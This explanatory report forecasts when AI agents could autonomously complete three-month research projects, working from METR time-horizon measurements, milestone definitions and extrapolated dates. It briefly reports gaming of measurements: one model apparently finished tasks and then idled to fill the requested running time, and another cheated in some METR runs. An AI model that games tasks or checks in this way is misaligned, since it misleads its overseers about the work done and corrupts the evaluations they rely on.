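# When could AI systems complete research projects of several months on their own?

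## What counts as an AI completing a research project of several months?

Automated research means using artificial intelligence to carry out investigations that people would otherwise do. Most of the evidence about it comes from software and AI research, where an experiment is usually a program that a computer can run from start to finish. AI companies already give their systems tasks that would take a researcher hours or days. Forecasters differ by years on when such systems could do a project that now takes a small team a few months, without human help. They disagree partly about how fast AI will improve and partly because they forecast different things under similar names.

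The systems considered here are agents. An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model can only answer. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) contrasts a chat assistant, which gives advice, with a coding agent, which opens the project's files, changes them, runs the tests and fixes what failed. The agent can do this because ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the model's actions. The model writes an action, such as a terminal command, and the harness executes it and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out.

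Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from its competitor OpenAI, are two such harnesses. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, use "agent" for the model and its harness together, and their own results give a reason to. They told agents to work for a stated length of time and recorded when each one stopped. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra came within 5% of the requested time in 61% of its runs inside Codex, but in only 27% of its runs on the same tasks inside Claude Code. (Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the harness.)

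### Three lengths of time

"Several months" can refer to the labour a project would require from people, the calendar time a team would take, or the time an agent spends running. Labour is measured in person-hours, the total hours worked by everyone involved. Three people who finish a project in three months have used three months of calendar time and nine work-months of labour. An agent doing the same project might run for two days or six weeks, and its running time can't be calculated from the labour or calendar time people would need.

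The best-known measurements of AI ability are based on how much human labour a task takes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, publishes "time horizons", which are how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. As Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out, human time is a proxy for difficulty here. It does not measure how long the AI takes, so an AI with a time horizon of 16 hours may well finish a 16-hour task in one hour.

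Running time is a poor guide to how much work an agent has done. *AgentTime* requested running times from about a minute to 60 hours, but Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the request. When the requested time for the same task grew 16-fold, Fable ran 1.9 times longer and Astra 12.1 times longer. Astra did not always spend the extra time working. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish the task and then run a command to wait.

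Running time also adds up across copies of an agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts it in "agent-workdays" of eight hours each. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, and not how many researchers they could replace.

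### The example project

A research project of several months might, for example, take three people working full-time for three months. That is nine work-months of about 167 hours each, or about 1,500 person-hours.

Suppose the three want to know whether a cheaper recipe for training language models still works on bigger models. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists the tasks such work involves. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, and divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In the example, the team first decides to spend three months on this recipe rather than on another idea. It plans which model sizes to train and what to compare them with. It writes the training code and assembles the data, then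 starts the runs and watches them for faults. Finally, it interprets the results and writes a paper.

Real projects seldom pass through these categories in order. In week five, for example, a promising early result might turn out to come from a bug in the evaluation code. Someone has to notice the bug, work out which earlier findings are now invalid, and judge whether the question still deserves the remaining eight weeks. None of these steps has an answer key, which is the biggest difference between such a project and the tasks on which METR and others test agents. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) make the same distinction in *Timelines Forecast*. They treat a month-long software project with clear instructions and ready-made tests as one milestone, and the same project with only a vague description of what it should deliver as a later, harder one.

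An agent should count as having completed the project if it produces findings, code and a write-up that a competent researcher in the field would accept as equal to what a human team would have produced. It need not follow the same steps as the team. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarise key findings, which human researchers write for each other but AIs might not need if they have other ways to communicate. A well-founded negative result, such as "the recipe fails on large models", also counts, since the team might have reached the same conclusion.

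The project is only roughly equivalent to a single task that would take one person 1,500 hours. It differs in several ways, some of which make it harder than such a task and others easier.

- The team works in parallel. No chain of steps in which each waits for the last can be longer than three months, which is about 500 hours of one person's work. A lone researcher's 1,500-hour task can contain a chain three times as long, with three times the opportunity for an early mistake to spoil what follows.
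- The team spends part of its labour on coordination. If each member gives a fifth of the week to meetings, reviews and explaining things to the other two, some 300 of the 1,500 hours go on that, and a single agent with all the material in front of it could skip most of them. Several agents sharing the work would have coordination costs of their own.
- Three people bring three sets of skills, and they keep several strands of work consistent with one another. An agent would have to cover all of it.

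Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how much further an AI that already handles month-long projects in large codebases without ready-made tests would have to progress before it could also run several projects that depend on each other. Their central estimates were 1.2 and 1.4 months of progress at the pace of 2024, and forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave two months. Lifland and Jurkovic's estimates were this low because they thought an AI with the other skills would already have most of this one. These are all guesses, but they suggest that the team structure matters less than the length and vagueness of the work. Counting the full 1,500 hours as one task is therefore probably the cautious choice, because it makes no allowance for the shorter chain of steps or the time saved on meetings.

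A project that takes an experienced team 1,500 hours would, however, count as longer than that on METR's scale, because the scale measures labour by people with little background in the particular project. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an essay on METR's data, compares a work-month on the scale to a new hire's first project, or to what a researcher can do in the first month after switching teams. According to the essay, the metric also does not yet define very long horizons precisely.

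### How much help, and how often it has to work

"Autonomously" can mean anything from a person approving every command before the agent executes it to a person handing over a topic and a budget and seeing only the finished paper. Epoch AI rates the tasks in its catalogue on a scale from 0 to 5, and the same scale can describe a whole project.

| Rating | The AI's part, after Epoch AI | In the example project |
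|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The team works without AI |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The AI tidies the wording of the paper |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the work; a person drives and reviews everything | The AI writes functions that a researcher has specified |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | The AI builds the evaluation code; the team chooses each experiment |
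| 4 | Does most of the work from a general request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves | The AI runs the study; a researcher reads a weekly report and redirects it |
| 5 | Does all of it with little or no human involvement | A person supplies the topic and reads the result |

The target here is the last row, which seems to differ little from the row above in hours of human work. A supervisor who reads one report a week for three months might spend ten hours on the project, less than 1% of its labour, but could use that time to point out that the week-five result looks too good to be true. The share of hours saved can therefore approach 100% while the project still depends on a person. Counting interventions is more informative, and OpenAI does this for its own researchers' tasks. The content of each intervention matters, because a colleague who suggests a different baseline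 has helped with the research, while a security officer who grants an agent access to a computing cluster has not.

"Could" can also mean different things. It might mean that an agent has completed such a project once, perhaps on the best of many attempts and with a question that happened to suit it, or that it succeeds half the time or four times in five, the two rates METR reports. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an agent that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of producing at least one good result in three attempts. For a program with a quick test, that is nearly as good as reliability, because someone can test all three results and keep one that passes. It helps much less for a research paper, because someone must first find out which of the three papers is right, and that may take a skilled reader days or weeks.

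Lifland and Jurkovic add to METR's definition the condition that the AI must finish at least as quickly and as cheaply as a person would. Without a condition like this, the question loses much of its practical interest, because nobody would replace three researchers with an agent that costs as much as fifty. A fair reading of "could" is that the AI succeeds on at least half of such projects and costs no more than the human team would. A stricter version raises the success rate to four in five. The answer also depends on who has access to the AI, because AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and the first success may come some time before outsiders can try the same thing.

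### Milestones that resemble it

Companies and forecasters rarely ask about a three-person, three-month project. They name milestones, and the dates they give belong to those.

The easiest of these is OpenAI's "automated research intern", which OpenAI defines as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. Three to five days of work are 24 to 40 person-hours, so the example project is about forty to sixty times longer. Because people define the intern's tasks and direct its work, it is around 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

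OpenAI's next goal is the "automated AI researcher", a system able to advance deep learning (the technique behind current AI) and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) under human supervision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced it in an October 2025 livestream as "a legitimate AI researcher" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. If it could also complete the research, it would be at least as hard to build as a system that could do the example project, and harder if its results had to improve on the best work in the field. But the published wording includes no task length, success rate or price, and "under human supervision" allows for the weekly report. OpenAI could plausibly declare this goal met while agents still needed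 a person on every project of several months.

The term "automated coder" comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an automated coder as an AI that can fully automate the coding work of a company building general-purpose AI, replacing its whole coding staff. In a later update, the group rewords the definition so that the leading company must prefer firing its software engineers to giving up AI for coding. Under this wording, human engineers can still be useful, as long as the AI alone is worth more than the engineers alone.

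An AI might reach this milestone before or after it can complete the example project. The milestone is easier in that it leaves out what the group calls research taste (skill in setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them), which the example project requires. It is harder in that it covers all the code of a very large organisation, while the three-person team can choose a manageable part. The forecasters are unsure what task length the automated coder corresponds to. One of them asks whether a time horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years.

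Lifland and Jurkovic's older "superhuman coder" standard is much more demanding. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the best of those engineers. An agent that completed the example project at the speed and cost of a human would fall far short of this standard.

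Full automation of AI research is the hardest of these standards to meet, and sources describe it in different ways. The AI Futures Project's "superhuman AI researcher" has the research taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes AI research done without human involvement, by a system that could plausibly build its own successor. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a threshold of 99% automation.

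An AI that could fully automate AI research could also complete the example project, at least if the project were in that field, so the date of full automation is also the latest date for the example project. But an AI could complete the example project well before full automation. If an agent could complete half of all three-month projects, people would still have to do the other half, run longer programmes, and decide which projects should get scarce computing power. Full automation of AI research also wouldn't show that AI could complete projects in chemistry or medicine, where a project of the same length includes weeks at a laboratory bench.

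## How is the length of task that an AI can complete measured?

Most forecasts about long projects start from METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced them to get round two weaknesses of ordinary AI tests. A score of, say, 70% is hard to relate to any actual job, and after a year or two the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores are hard to tell apart. Time horizons are based on the time a person needs for a task, which is easier to interpret. In principle it also has no upper limit, so models from 2019 and 2026 can be compared on one scale.

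METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs each AI on the same tasks several times, and works out how long a task has to take those people before the AI fails half the time.

### Collecting tasks and timing people

The first suite contained 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps in a programmer's work, lasting between one and 30 seconds, which METR added to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven were research engineering problems in machine learning from a collection called RE-Bench, each with a fixed length of eight hours.

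In a three-second task, the agent has to pick out the shell script from four file names. In a nine-minute task, it has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to infer the rules for converting data between two formats from examples and write a program that applies them. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it is given a program that tests trading strategies and has to make it run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions.

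A computer scores all of these tasks. Some have only a right or wrong answer. Others produce a score on a continuous scale, which METR converts to success or failure by setting a threshold at human level. On the RE-Bench problems, an agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average but no background in the particular task. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of their 558 attempts succeeded. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people succeeded in two and eight hours, the task's length would be four hours, while the ordinary average would be five. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no human times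 and used its researchers' estimates.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR gives a task less weight the larger its family is, so that nine similar tasks count about as much as three unrelated ones. The time a task takes humans accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in the models' success rates, so it is a good but imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, mentions simple spatial reasoning as something people do quickly and AIs find hard. Other tasks would take a person an extremely long time but an AI hardly any.

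### From success rates to a time horizon

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve. This is an S-shaped curve, which here falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for a task and p(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds at it. The fit supplies two numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon H and the slope b, chosen so that the curve matches the agent's record of successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals H, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is one half. The logarithms to base 2 count doublings, so the step from one hour to two matters as much as the step from eight hours to sixteen. (Kwa and colleagues write the formula with natural logarithms. Their slope is b divided by 0.69, and the curve is the same.)

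The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which the agent reaches at a task length ln 4 / b (about 1.39 / b) doublings shorter than H. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for any success rate.

In spring 2026, METR measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The first is 5.2 times the second, or about 2.4 doublings. Dividing 1.39 by 2.4 gives a slope of about 0.6. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon at four hours, which would make the slope 0.7. The slope could also be less than 0.6, because 16 hours is a lower bound.

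A slope of 0.6 means that every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.6), or 0.55. The odds are even at 16 hours, 0.55 to one at 32 hours, and 0.3 to one at 64 hours. Converted into success rates, with H at 16 hours, this gives:

| Time a person needs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |
| 256 hours | 8% |
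| 1,500 hours (the example project) | 2% |

METR had almost no tasks longer than 16 hours, so the lower half of the table is extrapolated from the curve. The upper half shows that the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a 16-hour horizon still fails about one in twelve tasks that take a person an hour. With a steeper slope of 2, its 80% horizon would be ten hours rather than three, and it would hardly ever fail a one-hour task.

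This matters for the stricter version of the question, in which the AI has to succeed four times in five. In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and both doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 and 207 days. Individual models can depart from this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Older models had already reached about 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model's 50% horizon is almost eleven times as long as its 80% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of 0.4.

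The method is of little use for higher success rates. The curve for Mythos Preview implies a 95% horizon of about half an hour, but Kwa and colleagues consider their set of tasks too small to measure 95% horizons with any confidence.

The logistic curve also fits some task lengths better than others. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between tasks under a minute and longer ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, confirms that the time humans need for a task tracks its difficulty well overall, but finds a kink between two and 30 minutes. It treats the whole curve as a more complete summary of an agent than the 50% point.

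METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting. Until March 2026, its software added a penalty term that pulled the estimates away from the best fit. Removing this term lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### The series from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR adds new models to a running page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but lacks the staff to test every release. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main values up to February 2026. The table combines these with values from the original paper and later reports. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

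| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (upper bound over 20 hours) | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | Lee |
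| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | METR |

Part of this growth comes from agents getting better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failed runs, and o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failed runs, twice as many as GPT-4, although the tasks it failed were also harder.

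METR finds the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The newest of these models, o3, was well above the line. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks and newer models, the doubling time since the start of 2024 was 89 days.

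The ranges in brackets come from bootstrapping. METR draws a new set of task families, tasks and runs at random from the ones it has, fits the curve again, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks the suite happens to include. If a suite contains many tasks that are easy for AI given their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the growth from one model to the next hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

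The ranges do not account for the possibility that the whole suite differs from real work, because every redrawn suite contains the same kinds of task.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval of five to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few failures to establish an upper limit. Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate was double that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Many people took this as a sign of acceleration, but Lee doubts that the data can show it.

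According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, METR gave the same warning about the figure for Mythos Preview and considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

### Why the older tasks ran out

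Estimating an agent's horizon requires some tasks short enough for it to complete and others long enough for it to fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The January revision increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five last 16 hours or more. If one of those five has a faulty scoring program or resembles something in an AI's training data, it can move the success rate on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points, and running the agent more times on the same five tasks does not correct the error.

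Adding longer tasks is expensive, mainly because people have to be timed on them. If METR wanted three human attempts at a task that takes a work-month, it would need about 500 hours of skilled labour. The 2,529 hours that went into timing people for the first suite would have been enough for five such tasks if everyone had finished, but about half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed.

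The other difficulty is that agents improve while METR is still building the tasks. In the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff predicted in early 2026 that METR might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure agents through the end of the year.

METR can avoid most of the cost by estimating how long a task would take, but these estimates can be wrong. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems that comes with estimated times, and found that the estimates were too low for the easiest problems. If estimates are too low only for short tasks, weaker models get horizons that are too short, and progress looks faster than it was. Kwa and colleagues give this as the likely reason that the doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models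 on METR's own tasks.

Some people instead infer horizons from other tests. Naam describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Among the models METR has measured, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of this index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. This method avoids the need for more long tasks, but it is not independent evidence because it relies on METR's shorter tasks to convert points to hours.

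### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR estimates the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that more of them are open-ended. METR also tested research judgement, and the models did much worse on it than on coding.

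*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that the most recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week (about 40 hours). It also reports that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The example project is still nearly 40 times longer than the tasks these models can complete.

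The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, fits the earlier measurements reasonably well. GPT-5 had a horizon of three hours in August 2025, and Astra came out 13 months later. Going from three hours to 40 takes 3.7 doublings, or one every three and a half months. This calculation ignores the change of tasks between the two models, and the "working week" is a round number. Still, 110 days is slower than the 89 days that METR had found in January, so the update does not support the view that progress sped up further during 2026. (Both press accounts say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The 2025 paper had seven.)

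Nine days later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong, examined how much the results depend on the human times. METR's original analysis treats the length of each task as an exact number, even if it comes from two or three people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler let these lengths vary within plausible limits and recalculated the horizons.

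- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- The confidence intervals of the individual horizons became 14% wider.
- Including the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take more than ten hours, and leaving out that attempt makes the task look shorter than it is.
- A systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between different people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

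A factor of 2.3 in either direction gives a range of 17 to 92 hours for a 40-hour horizon. This wide range matters less for a forecast than for judging what Astra can do today, because a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the reported rate.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its more capable people, and asked METR for the data. If METR did assign tasks this way, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

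### Do the tasks and the people resemble real research?

METR needs self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Lee objects that much of people's work isn't like this. Tasks depend on other tasks and other people, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good. The example project has all of these features.

Ord observes that METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, which is another reason to expect faster progress on them than on other work. AI companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, so tasks that can be scored automatically are also the easiest to train on. The length of task that AI can complete might therefore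 grow quickly on METR's tasks but much more slowly in work that an expert has to assess.

Kwa and colleagues ran two experiments to test this objection. In the first, they rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 factors that make work "messy", such as limited resources, novelty, or surroundings that change while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is some evidence that the trend carries over, but it is weak evidence for a three-month project, because a computer could score even the messiest of these tasks.

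The second experiment used a small number of real changes to METR's software. Contractors took five to 18 times as long to make these changes as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. An agent with a 40-hour horizon may therefore be able to complete only tasks that would take someone who knows the codebase well two to eight hours.

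However, it would be wrong to multiply the whole example project by five or 18. Those ratios come from small repairs, where most of a newcomer's time probably goes on learning how the code works. A newcomer has to do this only once in a three-month project, so the ratio should be much smaller, though nobody has measured it for projects of that length.

The sample of people is also open to criticism. METR's 286 successful attempts average between three and four per task, excluding the very short tasks and those with estimated times. Most of the people had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which probably made them faster than the average professional, but they were unfamiliar with the tasks, which made them slower than an expert doing their usual work. Counting only successful attempts also shortens the times. These errors partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

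METR's reply to most of these objections is that it trusts the trend in time horizons more than their level. Kwa and colleagues argue that even if their measured horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, agents would complete a large share of week-long software tasks within a decade. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which take a year if horizons double every 3.6 months and almost two years if they double every seven.

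This is a good answer to the complaints about the people METR timed, because mistakes in their times mostly raise or lower all the horizons together. It is less convincing on the complaint about tidy tasks. If agents improve more slowly at work that no program can score, the gap between the benchmark and real research widens every year, and no fixed correction will close it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't rule this out. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to fix it, but argues from records of work inside OpenAI that the gap is already widening.

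## When would the measured trend reach projects of several months?

If the best time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the date at which it reaches a given length follows from a short formula:

date = start date + doubling time × log₂(target length / horizon at the start)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. The example project is 94 times as long, so it was about 6.55 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend would reach it 23.6 months later, in March 2028. The same model's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, which would need 8.9 doublings to reach the project's length.

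With the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, the projection can start later, from the roughly 40 hours that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The example project is 5.2 doublings from that point. The table gives dates for both starting points and three doubling times: the 3.6 months reported in November, a rounder four months, and the seven months of the original paper. All the dates are calculated by assuming that the doubling time stays constant, and they hold only if it does.

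| Doubling time | 50% success, from 16 hours in April 2026 | 50% success, from 40 hours in September 2026 | 80% success, from 3.1 hours in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | March 2028 | March 2028 | December 2028 |
| 4 months | June 2028 | May 2028 | March 2029 |
| 7 months | January 2030 | September 2029 | June 2031 |

The two starting points agree in the first row because a horizon of 16 hours in April, doubling every 3.6 months, grows to about 42 hours by September. They differ by four months in the last row because the horizon grew much faster between April and September than it would with a seven-month doubling time.

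The 16-hour figure was a lower bound. Malo and colleagues use 17.4 hours for the same model, which moves the dates by less than a month. If the true value was 32 hours, each date calculated from the 16-hour figure would come one doubling time earlier. The September starting point avoids this problem but depends on a round number from a news report.

Projecting the trend for 80% success from September requires guessing Astra's 80% horizon. If Astra's two horizons are as far apart as those of Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon is a little under eight hours, and the dates are December 2028, March 2029 and February 2031. Naam's comparison of success rates inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from a general capability index provides a rough check on this guess. His ratios imply index-based 80% horizons of six to nine hours in autumn 2026.

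### Which input moves the date most

The doubling time affects the date most. If the trend starts at 40 hours in September 2026, lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to seven months delays the 50% date by 18 months. The project is 5.2 doublings away, so each extra month of doubling time adds 5.2 months. The other inputs only change the number of doublings, and even large errors in them add or remove few.

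| Change in the calculation | Change in doublings | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) as the target | 3.2 fewer | 11 months earlier | 22 months earlier |
| A project three times longer or shorter | 1.6 more or fewer | 6 months either way | 11 months either way |
| A starting horizon 2.3 times higher or lower | 1.2 fewer or more | 4 months either way | 8 months either way |
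| 80% success instead of 50% | 2.4 more | 9 months later | 17 months later |

Estimates of the doubling time differ mainly because they include different models. Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days for models since 2023. METR's January figure for models since 2024 was 89 days. Starting from 40 hours, the trend would reach projects of several months in May 2029, July 2028 or December 2027, respectively.

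A short window picks up a change of pace sooner but contains fewer models. When METR first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, it had six data points for the newer trend, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. Later models supported this, and the post estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. It also plots a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. If the horizon grew at the faster pace through the end of 2026 and at the slower one after that, it would reach 1,500 hours around May 2029. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no sign of that slowdown so far.

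The choice of tasks also affects the trend, though METR (2026) describes the trend as only somewhat sensitive to it. METR measured human times for just five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Errors confined to these long tasks would distort the doubling time as well as the level.

Project size has little effect on the projected date. A full work-year of 2,000 hours is only 0.4 doublings longer than the example project, which adds six weeks at the faster pace. How many hours the project should count for is a bigger uncertainty. METR uses "long task" to mean a connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. It does not treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of an AI could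 solve them in parallel.

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the date when it would have a 50% chance of completing a three-person project depends on how the project's length is counted. If only the longest chain of steps counts, about 500 hours, the date is October 2027. If METR's newcomers would need three times as long as the experienced team, the project counts as 4,500 hours and the date is September 2028.

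The date would be earlier if a lower success rate were enough and later if a higher one were required. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, as estimated above for Mythos Preview, an agent succeeds at one task in ten when the task is 3.7 doublings longer than its 50% horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would complete a tenth of all projects like the example about 13 months before they completed half, so around February 2027. This is the least reliable estimate here, because METR has hardly any long tasks to check the far end of the curve. But it illustrates how agents could first complete such a project long before they can do so reliably.

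Even at an agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely between projects of the same length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the same holds for long projects, agents with a 50% horizon of several months would handle some kinds of project well and consistently fail at others. Running an agent again would help only on projects where its results are mixed.

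Unless it is very large, an error in the starting horizon affects the date less than the doubling time does. Lee quotes an interval of five to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans 3.7 doublings, or 13 months at the faster pace of 3.6 months per doubling. Naam notes that even a hundredfold gap between benchmark and reality is only about seven doublings. That gap would delay the date by two years at the faster pace and by almost four years if each doubling took seven months. These estimates assume that the horizon for real work doubles as fast as the one on the benchmark, which Naam denies.

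METR found similar exponential trends in domains outside software, but with different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. By the same arithmetic, a field with a horizon ten times shorter would reach the example project roughly a year later at the faster pace. This estimate covers only what an agent can do at a computer, and AI would not shorten an experiment that has to run for six months.

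### Published extrapolations

Most published extrapolations of METR's data stop at one work-month. Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if their results carried over to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Their extrapolation reaches one work-month between 2028 and 2031. METR (2025) was more cautious about research, writing in August that agents "may match human researchers at challenging months-long research projects in under a decade" if recent trends held.

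*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends the trend at two rates, doubling every four months, as for models since 2024, and every seven months, as for the whole series. Its author calls the exercise irresponsible but considers the faster rate the better guide. The essay advises against extending either trend much beyond a work-month, because by then AI may be speeding up AI research, and growth in computing power may run into limits around 2030. The example project is 3.2 doublings past a work-month, so the warning applies to every date for it.

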